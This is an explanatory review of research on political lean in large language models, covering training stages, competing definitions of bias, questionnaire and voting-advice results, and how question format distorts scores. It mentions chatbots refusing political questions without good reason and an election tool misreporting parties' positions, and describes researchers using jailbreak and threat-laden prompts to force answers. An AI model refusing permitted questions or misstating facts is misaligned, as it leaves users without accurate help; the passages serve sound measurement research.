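# Do large language models lean left, and why? The evidence and the competing explanations

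## What does it mean to say that a language model leans left?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models, and people ask them about politics. Since about 2023, researchers have given chatbots political quizzes, opinion polls and real parliamentary votes, and classified their answers as left or right. Most report a left lean, though they disagree about its size. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, sum up the earlier literature as finding models "moderate to slightly left-leaning", but they doubt that summary. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, accepts the left lean on abstract questionnaires but does not find it when models vote on concrete policies.

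In this literature, "lean" describes a model's output. Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology as the pattern of positions it expresses when asked political questions repeatedly. Political scientists similarly infer a senator's ideology from votes, without claiming to know the senator's private beliefs. But a voter who contradicts herself may feel some pressure to resolve the contradiction, and a politician has a reputation to protect, while no similar pressure keeps a model's answers consistent. They change with the wording of the question, the role the prompt assigns and the technical settings, so a measured lean depends on both the model and how it was questioned.

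### How a chatbot is made

According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), developers usually build a language model by collecting text, mostly from the web, pretraining the model on it, and then adjusting the model in two or more rounds. The collections reach trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Developers clean them, remove duplicates, give extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books, and filter out hate speech. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the filters can mistakenly discard legitimate text in dialects such as African American English. Data collection and filtering is the earliest stage at which a lean could enter, because even a developer with no political intentions decides whose writing the model will learn from.

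Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next more probable. Formally, it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the actual next tokens across the whole collection of text. This objective rewards resemblance to the text, not fairness or truth as such, so if the text favours one side of an argument, the model could too.

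The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. It may well continue a question with more questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which covers all later stages of training.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations that show how the chatbot should answer. People write some of these examples, and larger models now write many of them. If the examples are slanted on topics such as abortion or immigration, the chatbot could learn that slant. A larger model that writes examples could pass on its own slant in this way.

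Preference training comes next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became the template, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the supervised stage, then compared several answers to the same prompt and marked which they preferred. The team used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer the contractors would prefer. The language model then produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure adjusted the language model to favour high-scoring answers.

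A small group of contractors can influence a wide range of answers, because the reward model applies their tastes to prompts that none of them saw. If they slightly preferred answers that leaned one way politically, even without noticing, its scores could spread that preference to everything the chatbot writes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to human values in general. An overview for engineers, *Large Language Models* (2026), still lists the narrow pool of raters among the method's limits.

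Since 2022, some developers have skipped the reward model and trained the chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Others have a model judge the answers, which is cheaper, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the judging model may pass on its own biases. The same work describes preference training in commercial systems as a cycle in which developers keep revising the preference data, reward models and safety policies. The safety policies can also introduce a lean, because somebody has to decide which political statements count as harmful.

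Few companies publish enough detail for outsiders to follow a model through all these stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, a stage on long documents, and then supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning (training by reward). For the larger model, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The team deliberately included instruction-style examples in midtraining, so the base model had already seen the kind of material used in post-training. Comparing a base model's lean with its chatbot's may therefore separate the effect of ordinary text from the effect of instruction less cleanly than it seems to.

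The last point of entry is the system prompt, which requires no training. It is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic reports in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it uses the system prompt to tell Claude to give balanced information and avoid unsolicited political opinions, and that such prompts can change answers substantially. This complicates comparisons between products. Anthropic tested Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick with their system prompts, for example, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any.

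### What counts as left and right

The political terms "left" and "right" come from seating in the French National Assembly during the Revolution. In ordinary use, the left puts more weight on social equality, and the right is more willing to accept hierarchy, tradition or market outcomes. To study language models, researchers need something more mechanical, a rule that turns each answer into a score.

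One way to decide which answers count as left is to label the statements in advance. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) used 89 political statements. Two team members separately labelled whether agreeing with each one was left or right, and whether its subject was economic or cultural. Their labels mostly matched (Cohen's kappa was 0.77 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they sometimes differed, so even coding an answer as "left" involves some judgement.

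Faulborn and colleagues kept economic and cultural statements apart because research on the American public suggests that two dimensions describe its views better than one. On a single scale, a libertarian who wants low taxes and legal drugs comes out as a centrist, because the right-wing answer and the left-wing answer cancel out. Many of these studies borrow the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, a popular website that also uses two axes, one for economics and one running from authoritarian to libertarian. Faulborn and colleagues object that there is little documentation of how the website's makers developed and tested the propositions, that some are loaded, and that at least one concerns astrology. They drew part of their own set from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades.

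When a study compares models with real politicians or parties, what counts as left depends on the country. American studies mostly have two parties to compare against. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 measures that had come before Congress, and compared their votes with those of 1,327 members. Europe has more parties, and they do not fit as neatly on a single left–right line. Political scientists often place them on an economic left–right axis and a cultural axis called GAL-TAN, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application that matches a person's answers to the positions of German parties, so a left lean in that study means closeness to the parties of the German left. Barmettler put the 75 questions of Smartvote,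 the Swiss equivalent, to 66 models and compared them with 184 elected members of the Swiss National Council.

These scales do not convert into one another. Supporting universal health insurance marks a speaker as left of centre in the United States, but most conservative parties in much of Europe accept it. The same answers could therefore place a model on the left of an American scale and near the middle of a European one. The word "liberal" also varies in meaning. An American "liberal" is on the left, while Switzerland's liberal party, the FDP, favours low taxes and a smaller state.

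### Four things called bias

Aldahoul and colleagues point out that political scientists tend to avoid the term "political bias". In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth. Political bias would have to be a gap from neutrality, which has no settled definition. Researchers who study language models use the term anyway, for at least four different quantities.

**Distance from the scale's midpoint** is the commonest. Faulborn and colleagues compute it as follows. For the left-wing statements, take the share of answers that agree and subtract the share that disagree; call the result B(left). Do the same for the right-wing statements to get B(right). The score is then

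(B(right) − B(left)) / 2

which runs from −1, wholly left, to +1, wholly right. The team also had each statement rewritten to express the opposite view. A model that agrees with a statement and with its opposite scores zero, and they would not call it biased.

A score of zero is hard to interpret, though. It can come from moderate answers throughout, or from strongly left answers on some topics and strongly right ones on others. Aldahoul and colleagues believe the second pattern explains many models' moderate totals. A zero can also come from noise. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) cautions that some small models land near the centre of the Political Compass because their answers follow the format of the question and hardly respond to its content. Nor is the centre inherently neutral. Moderate views are themselves a political position, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue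 in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, and a test's midpoint depends on which statements its designers choose.

**Distance from public opinion** uses survey responses as the baseline instead of the midpoint. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that Stanford researchers built to compare models' answers with American polling. This baseline reflects real opinions, but it varies by country and over time. A model that matches Americans this year may not match Germans, or Americans five years from now, even if its answers stay the same.

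**Distance from expert opinion** makes sense only for questions that experts can answer. Economists can estimate how a tariff affects prices, but they have no special authority on how much a country should value cheap goods over factory jobs. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw this line when choosing topics in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They treat whether the climate is changing as a factual question and whether to tax carbon as a policy dispute in which values count.

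**Unequal treatment of the two sides** concerns what a chatbot does for its users, and can be measured without placing the model on a political scale. Anthropic sends a model pairs of requests, such as one to defend Democratic health policy and one to defend Republican health policy. It then checks whether the answers are equally thorough and willing, whether they acknowledge counterarguments, and whether the model refuses either request. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing political questions without good reason. A model could lean left on every questionnaire and still write equally good speeches for both parties, or show no lean on questionnaires and write better speeches for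 one party.

Methods differ in who judges whether treatment is equal. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly use language models as graders. Stray and colleagues ask people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of an answer, and call it neutral when approval is as high as it can be while staying equal between the sides. By that standard, an answer is not neutral just because it falls at a test's zero point or matches average public opinion.

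There is an old argument that a developer can't satisfy all these standards at once. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and held that no one could achieve all three together. For example, a company may aim to favour nobody and still release a product that helps one side.

### One answer against three baselines

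Suppose researchers ask a chatbot many times whether it agrees with the statement "The government should tax carbon emissions", and count agreement as left-leaning. All the figures in this example are invented. The chatbot agrees in 80% of runs and disagrees in the rest. In a survey, 55% of the public and 90% of the relevant experts agree.

| Baseline | Agreement | Where the chatbot's 80% stands |
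| --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint of the scale | 50% | 30 points to the left |
| Public opinion | 55% | 25 points to the left |
| Expert opinion | 90% | 10 points to the right |

The chatbot's answers are the same in every row, but depending on the baseline, a journalist could truthfully report a large left lean, a slightly smaller one, or a small lean to the right. (Faulborn and colleagues' formula would give a score of −0.6, which is the top row's 30 points as a fraction of the 50 available, provided that the chatbot answers the reversed statement consistently.) Which baseline is right is a separate question that arithmetic cannot settle.

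Comparing the chatbot with the public can also mislead, because the 55% is a share of people and the 80% is a share of the chatbot's repeated answers. If the chatbot always gave the majority's answer, it would score 100%, which is 45 points to the left of the public.

None of these numbers measures unequal treatment. To test for that, the researchers would have to ask the chatbot for one essay in favour of the tax and one against it. If it wrote three developed paragraphs for the first and a few bullet points for the second, it would be treating the sides unequally, whatever its score on the statement.

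### The candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed several causes for the lean, which can all be partly true at once. The text that models learn from may contain more left-of-centre writing or give it more weight. The people who rate answers may prefer left-of-centre ones, or the training based on their ratings may produce a lean the raters didn't have. Developers' rules against harmful content may rule out more right-wing statements than left-wing ones. The way test questions are posed may also create or inflate part of the lean. For instance, the models in Barmettler's study were closest to the left on a questionnaire and closest to the centre on real referendums. On some questions, the evidence may favour the answer that the scale codes as left, so the test counts agreement with the evidence as a lean.

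## What answers do chatbots give on political tests and opinion polls?

The most direct way to test a chatbot for political lean is to give it a questionnaire written for people and score its answers as a person's would be scored. Researchers were doing this within two months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most results place chatbots left of centre, but the earliest describe models that are now obsolete, and some later ones include models that scored near the centre or slightly to the right.

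### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

In January 2023 Jochen Hartmann and colleagues, at universities in Munich and Hamburg, asked ChatGPT to respond to the statements in a German and a Dutch voting advice application. They concluded that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". Brookings' *The politics of AI* quotes this phrase and also shows how quickly such behaviour could change. In mid-April Brookings confirmed a claim that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. By early May ChatGPT would write about Trump as well.

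Fabio Motoki and colleagues tried a different design in the same year. They put the Political Compass questions to a model repeatedly, sometimes with no role and sometimes with an instruction to answer as an American Democrat or Republican would, and compared the results. The answers given without a role resembled the Democratic ones, according to the literature review in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025). This design depends on the impersonations being accurate. If the model plays Republicans as caricatures, its ordinary answers will look far from Republican even when they are moderate.

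Simon Willison, in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found a more basic problem. The paper had tested an older GPT-3 model called Da Vinci, not the model behind ChatGPT. Its multiple-choice format also made the model choose a side, whereas open questions were far more likely to get an even-handed reply. A follow-up, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), compared ChatGPT with the average American and again reported a mismatch in values.

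David Rozado used many tests because any single one may have quirks. In 2023 he gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them returned a progressive result. The next year he gave 11 tests to 24 chatbots, and most of the tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre. Mind Matters' *Are Chatbots Biased?* (2024) called the results "obvious and dramatic". Agreement among the tests is only partly reassuring, though, because many of them use the same agree-or-disagree format and could share its faults.

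Rozado also examined European politics by scoring the tone of what chatbots wrote about political parties, from −1 for wholly negative to +1 for wholly positive. Left-leaning parties averaged +0.71 and right-leaning parties +0.15, so the chatbots were less positive about the right but not negative on average. Tone is only a loose guide to agreement, because an accurate account of a party in a corruption scandal will contain negative words whatever the writer's politics.

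### Chatbots take the Wahl-O-Mat

German researchers have an unusually good questionnaire in the Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education updates before each major election. A team that includes political scientists, statisticians and young voters writes the statements. Each party then declares whether it agrees, disagrees or is neutral, so researchers don't have to decide for themselves which answers are left-wing.

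Each statement scores 1 if the model and the party give the same answer, 0.5 if one is neutral and the other takes a definite position, and 0 if they give opposite answers. The agreement score is the average over all statements. A model that answered "neutral" to everything would score 50% with any party that had taken a definite position on everything, so a score well below 50% means the model and the party gave opposite answers more often than the same answer.

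Luca Rettenberger, Markus Reischl and Mark Schutera used this method in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), with the statements for that year's European election. They gave each statement once to open models, which anybody can download and run. The larger models gave answers closer to those of left-leaning parties.

The same three researchers then worked with David Exler to put the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the German federal election of February 2025 to seven open models, in the original German and in English translation. Dormuth and colleagues put the same statements to three models, five times each: GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also used the Wahl-O-Mat's option of giving some statements double weight. Average agreement with the main parties was as follows.

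| Party | Exler and colleagues, German | Exler and colleagues, English | Dormuth and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Die Linke (left) | 68% | 67% | 76% |
| Greens (centre-left) | 67% | 66% | 79% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 67% | 65% | 77% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 47% | 43% | 47% |
| AfD (far right) | 39% | 36% | 28% |

(Dormuth and colleagues' text gives 33% for the AfD, but their figures for the three models average 28%.)

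In both studies, the models agreed much more with the three left-of-centre parties than with the others. Their agreement with the CDU/CSU was just under half, so they did not reject the centre-right's whole programme. They agreed far less with the AfD.

The percentages describe the models' answers after researchers used prompts to get past any refusal to give opinions. DeepSeek V3 at first replied that it was neutral because, as an AI, it could not give personal opinions, so Dormuth and colleagues told it to act as a voter. They sometimes had to ask ChatGPT to behave like a human. Exler and colleagues told their models to act as an honest bot that evaluates political statements with its opinion.

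GPT-4o's agreement with some parties also varied between runs. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 1.7 points for the SPD and 11.8 points for Die Linke. A study that asks each question only once could therefore get a score quite different from the average.

### Do larger models lean further?

Exler and colleagues' main claim is that the lean grows with a model's size, measured in parameters. To compare models, they turned each model's agreement scores into a single position. They placed the five parties in the Bundestag at equal steps from −1 for Die Linke to +1 for the AfD, in seating order, and averaged these positions, weighting each by the model's agreement with that party.

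In English, Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, agreed with Die Linke on 79% of statements, with the SPD and the Greens on 70% each, with the CDU/CSU on 38% and with the AfD on 25%. Its weighted average is about −0.25, a quarter of the way from the centre to the left-hand end of the scale. Models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged 9% of the way to the left-hand end, those with 32 billion 14%, and those with 70 billion 22%.

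These percentages look small partly because of how the scale works. Every model's answers match every party's positions on at least one issue, so no model could score near either end. The scale also places the Greens at exactly zero because they sit in the middle of the chamber, so answers that match Green policies do not count towards a left lean.

Neutral answers can't be the only reason small models look moderate. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements and so agreed about equally with every party. But neither the 8-billion nor the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave any neutral answers in English, and the larger one was further left. It agreed with the AfD on 25% of the statements, compared with 38% for the smaller one, and with Die Linke on 79%, compared with 63%.

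Other factors mattered less. The Llama 3 models scored about three points further left than the equivalent Llama 2 models. Translating the statements changed a model's score by 3.5 points on average. Models usually scored further left in English, though DeepSeek R1 did the opposite. DeepSeek R1 scored only 1.8 points closer to the centre than s1, an American model of the same size, so Exler and colleagues found little sign that a model's country of origin matters.

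*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found no significant effect of size among 30 open models with between 2 billion and 176 billion parameters. This may be compatible with Exler and colleagues' result. Peng and colleagues compared models from many developers, and differences between developers could easily hide an effect of size. Exler and colleagues compared small and large models from the same family, which is a better test of size, but they had only two such pairs.

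### Naming the parties

Asking chatbots about parties by name produces a different order. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) collected party ratings from ChatGPT and Gemini around that year's European elections. Among German parties, the Greens had the highest average score for how strongly the chatbot would recommend them to voters, at 8.1. The SPD and the CDU both scored 7.0, the liberal FDP 6.4, Die Linke 5.5 and the AfD 2.1.

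Die Linke was near the top when models answered policy statements, but it falls behind the CDU in these ratings. A model rating a party by name can draw on the party's reputation, and much of what journalists and opponents have written about Die Linke concerns its fitness to govern and its descent from East Germany's ruling party. That may be why the ratings favour established parties near the centre as well as parties of the left. A chatbot's answers on policy do not reliably predict which party it will recommend.

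Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several popular models a candidate test that the news outlet Altinget made for Denmark's 2022 general election. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes the models as centrist or left of centre. All the most popular chatbots also tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

Matching a voter to a party is a different task, because the voter supplies the opinions. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a language model's recommendations to German voters with those of a benchmark it calls the Expert model. In one comparison, the language model recommended the AfD to 29% of voters and Die Linke to 2%, while the benchmark recommended them to 19% and 5%. Most of the differences were within the left and right blocs, so the language model mainly moved right-wing voters between right-wing parties. Its recommendation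 matched voters' views better than the party they had voted for in just over half of cases, and worse in about 12%. These results don't suggest that a chatbot that leans left on questionnaires will necessarily steer voters left.

A chatbot can mislead voters by misreporting what parties stand for. Dormuth and colleagues checked Wahl.Chat, an election tool built on an OpenAI model with access to the parties' programmes, against the positions that the parties had given to the Wahl-O-Mat. Its answers differed in 25% of cases, mostly because one answer was neutral and the other was not. It stated the reverse of a party's position in 5.5% of cases. The rate was highest for the CDU and the FDP, at 7.9%, or about three statements in 38. For example, both parties had said that new heating systems should be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat reported that they would oppose this,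 which made them look greener than they were. Its explanation was that the FDP wanted to promote climate-friendly technology and so might oppose such heaters.

### American survey questions

For the United States, researchers more often borrow questions from opinion polls, as a Stanford team did for OpinionQA in 2023. Peng and colleagues used questions from the Pew Research Center and the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They asked 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East each question ten times, shuffling the order of the answer options. On four topics that divide Democrats from Republicans (the presidential election, immigration, abortion, and which party handles which issues better), they coded every answer as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral.

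Their score combines the direction of a model's answers with their consistency. The direction is

(pro-Democrat answers − pro-Republican answers) / all answers

which runs from −1 to +1. They then multiply it by

1 − H / log₂3

where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread over the three categories. If a model always gives the same kind of answer, H is 0 and the direction counts in full. If its answers divide equally among the three, H reaches its maximum of log₂3, about 1.58, and the score falls to zero.

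The 41 models that gave enough usable answers averaged +0.23. Peng and colleagues called ten of them left-leaning (above 0.4), 19 centre-left (from 0 to 0.4) and 12 centre-right (from −0.4 to 0). No model scored below −0.4. Centre-right was the most common class among the American models in the regional breakdown, with seven models, compared with six centre-left and three left-leaning.

This is the clearest exception to the usual finding, but the penalty for inconsistency pulls scores towards the middle. A model that gives the pro-Democrat answer 80% of the time and the pro-Republican answer 20% of the time has a direction of 0.6, but the penalty reduces its score to 0.33. It therefore counts as centre-left, in the same class as a model at 0.01. The penalty works equally on both sides and never changes a score from left to right, so the 12 centre-right models did give more pro-Republican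 than pro-Democrat answers on these topics, though some gave only slightly more.

Refusals are a bigger concern. Models gave usable answers only 66% of the time on average, even though the team followed up refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to play a character free of its usual rules. For closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the average was 45%. If a model is more willing to answer some questions than others, its score may not reflect its leanings on the questions it didn't answer.

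Google's models appear at both ends of the ranking. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, had the lowest score at −0.39, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of the highest at +0.80. The developer's country didn't significantly predict a model's score, and these two results suggest that the developer may not be a good predictor either.

For subjects they considered less partisan, Peng and colleagues measured how much concern a model expressed, without assigning its answers to a party. On a five-point scale, concern averaged 3.15 for climate change and 3.51 for discrimination, both only moderately above the middle. Some models scored 1 on climate change, the lowest possible. The group most concerned about discrimination included models from both the centre-left and centre-right classes, so a model's answers on abortion and immigration did not determine its answers on other subjects.

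Peng and colleagues (2026) have since published the study in a journal, but the models in it date from April 2023 to September 2024. The counts show that the left lean was general but never universal, and they are weak evidence about which current models are exceptions.

### The Washington Post's test of 2026

*The Washington Post* tested six newer models in June 2026 on political questions designed by researchers. It turned personalisation off and asked each model to answer in 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The shares below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model names from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

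| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (SpaceX) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Every model gave more left-only than right-only answers. That includes Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, and Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup. GPT-5.5 also backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system.

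Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced, with left-only answers exceeding right-only ones by seven points for each. Gemini's gap was small because it nearly always presented both sides, whereas Grok usually presented only one side but gave the left's only slightly more often than the right's. On trans rights, for example, Grok gave only the right-leaning position, which is also Musk's.

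GPT-5.5's single right-only answer made up 3% of its total, so there were only about 30 questions. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, and Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% are only one answer apart. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is more than 20 answers, which is far too many to put down to chance or to one reader's judgement.

The most obvious objection is to the 30-word limit. It leaves room for one argument and a reason, so a model that would normally discuss both sides may keep only the one it rates as stronger. When critics re-ran the questions without the limit and the newspaper's other writing instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude gave far fewer one-sided answers. But Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words almost every time, so the limit does not force a model to be one-sided. It probably makes an existing preference more visible than it would be in a longer answer.

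The labels also drew objections. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. Under the *Post*'s scheme, the other models' arguments against conquest would count as left-leaning. But most American conservatives don't campaign for wars of conquest, so those answers are poor evidence of a left lean. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that a chatbot could give them only by treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion.

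The newspaper had already acknowledged that political topics rarely divide neatly along party lines, but it pointed out that its questions covered a wide range and that it had checked the models' answers for consistency. Neither point addresses the conquest question, since a model can consistently oppose something that hardly anyone supports. The objections therefore cast more doubt on the exact percentages, especially GPT-5.5's 80%, than on the ranking of the models, which all faced the same questions and the same limit.

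Google told the *Post* that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses that favour no ideology. Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally and that it tests for bias before every launch. OpenAI, SpaceX, DeepSeek and Gab did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

### Where the results agree and where they differ

The studies agree most on the direction of the lean. The average model scored left of center on tests using German party positions, American survey items and a newspaper's open questions. This held for models from both American and Chinese developers. No study covered here found a group of mainstream models that leaned right on average. This agreement is harder to dismiss than any single result because the scoring methods have different weaknesses.

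The tests agree much less on the size of the lean than on its direction, and their different scales explain only part of the disagreement. In the *Post*'s test, which used the same method for every chatbot, the share of left-only answers still ranged from 7% to 80%. A single figure for how far chatbots lean left therefore hides most of the variation.

Models can also change between versions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the results of political quizzes given to seven chatbots, five mainstream and two overtly political. Only Grok had shifted noticeably in response to political change in Washington, and the newer chatbots aimed at conservatives performed unevenly. Gab's Arya also leaned left in the *Post*'s test, so a developer's stated politics are evidently not enough to determine its chatbot's answers.

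Results also differ by country, partly because countries have different parties. The left lean in the German results would look much weaker without the AfD, and in Denmark some models came out as centrist.

The least settled question is which issues produce the lean, because most studies publish a total and give little detail on individual questions. GPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers on taxing the wealthy, public healthcare and the death penalty. But Aldahoul and colleagues report strongly right-leaning positions on some topics, and the models in Barmettler's study were near the centre on real referendums. Grok's answer on trans rights is an exception for one model on one issue. The centre-right models in Peng and colleagues' study are a broader exception, since the topics included immigration and abortion, where one would expect a left-leaning chatbot to show its lean.

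## How much of the measured lean comes from the way the questions are put?

A questionnaire can distort a model's score by making its answers vary randomly from one attempt to the next, or by shifting them consistently in one direction. Random variation makes any single result unreliable, but it favours neither side, and over many questions it pulls the average towards the middle. Only a consistent shift could make a neutral model look left-wing. Critics of the political tests have documented a lot of random variation and some consistent shifts, and later studies have tried to correct for both.

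### Making the model pick a side

The Political Compass test offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 12 papers that had used the test on language models by February 2024. Ten of them used forced choice, telling the model to pick one of the options. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested nothing else.

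Röttger and colleagues then gave ten models the 62 propositions and the four options without the instruction to choose one. Three of the four OpenAI models never picked an option, and the fourth picked one only once. The most compliant model, from Mistral, picked one for 76% of the propositions. The team read 100 of the replies in which a model picked nothing. Only six were refusals, but in 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it set out arguments for both sides.

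If a model takes a side only when forced to, that side is weak evidence of what it tells ordinary users. It is still some evidence, because a model with no tendency either way should pick left and right about equally often when forced. But a forced test can't measure how strong the tendency is, because a model that would normally explain both sides can get the same score as one that always argues for the left. The 30-word limit in *The Washington Post*'s test may also have pushed models to take a side, though less strongly.

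The instruction used to force an answer also matters. The team tried four of increasing force, the last of which claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 ignored nearly all of them. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the instructions included threats. A study's results therefore depend partly on which models followed its instructions.

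In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice format with a writing task that still required a clear stance. They asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write a blog post, opinion piece or similar text about each proposition, and used GPT-4 to classify whether the text agreed with it. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in writing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model made the opposite change on any proposition. About two thirds of the changes on economic questions were from left to right, and most of those on social questions were from authoritarian to libertarian.

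This could mean that multiple choice exaggerates the economic left lean. But every changed answer went from agreement to disagreement, so the two formats may differ only in how readily a model agrees. Two of the researchers checked 200 written answers by hand, and 79% disagreed with the proposition. A model that disagrees with nearly every proposition will score further right on any left-wing proposition it agreed with in multiple choice. The format clearly affects the score, but the experiment can't show which format is more accurate.

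### Rewording the question

Much smaller changes also moved the scores. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question, using words such as "opinion", "view" and "thoughts". The Compass runs from −10 to +10 on each axis, and negative scores are left or libertarian. Asking GPT-3.5 to state its opinion, instead of how it "perceives" the propositions, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. A similar change moved Mistral's economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. These shifts are larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass website's 2020 chart. Across the ten versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14.

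Both models scored further left under some wordings than others, but they stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten.

Part of the instability may come from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among possible answers. Röttger and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the model always give its most likely answer. If one wording makes agreement 51% likely and another makes it 49% likely, the recorded answer reverses even though the probabilities have hardly changed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* warns that such settings can hide the spread of a model's answers while amplifying its sensitivity to wording.

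*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) tested models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics and found them relatively consistent across paraphrases. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions, since it did not do so on the other 39. The dispute is partly about how much consistency is enough.

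Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, separated the possible influences more systematically by putting the same ten wordings to four small open models under eight combinations of technical settings, including temperature. Only one setting had a significant effect, and only on one model. Wording had a strong effect on the economic scores and a less consistent one on the social scores. On 8 Values, a similar online quiz, wording significantly affected every score of every model.

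Kamal and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, training each further on one of eight datasets, four political and four not. With everything else held constant, the models changed between 27% and 60% of their answers. Whether the data was political made no consistent difference. Llama 3 changed 37% of its answers after training on film reviews and 44% after news articles, but 51% after general conversations and 42% after political ones.

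Kamal and colleagues doubt that the test measures a model's politics at all, since few people would change their views on taxation after reading film reviews. Their result is limited because the models had between four and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the large commercial ones, and the count of changed answers includes small steps such as "strongly agree" to "agree". Still, it means that a shift in a Compass score after retraining is weak evidence that anyone put politics into the training.

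### The order of options and the habit of agreeing

Models can also favour an answer because of its place in the list. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) notes in its review of this research that asking "do you agree or disagree" can give a different answer from "do you disagree or agree". If a test always lists "strongly disagree" first, a model that prefers the first option will tend to disagree, which can affect its political score even though the preference isn't political.

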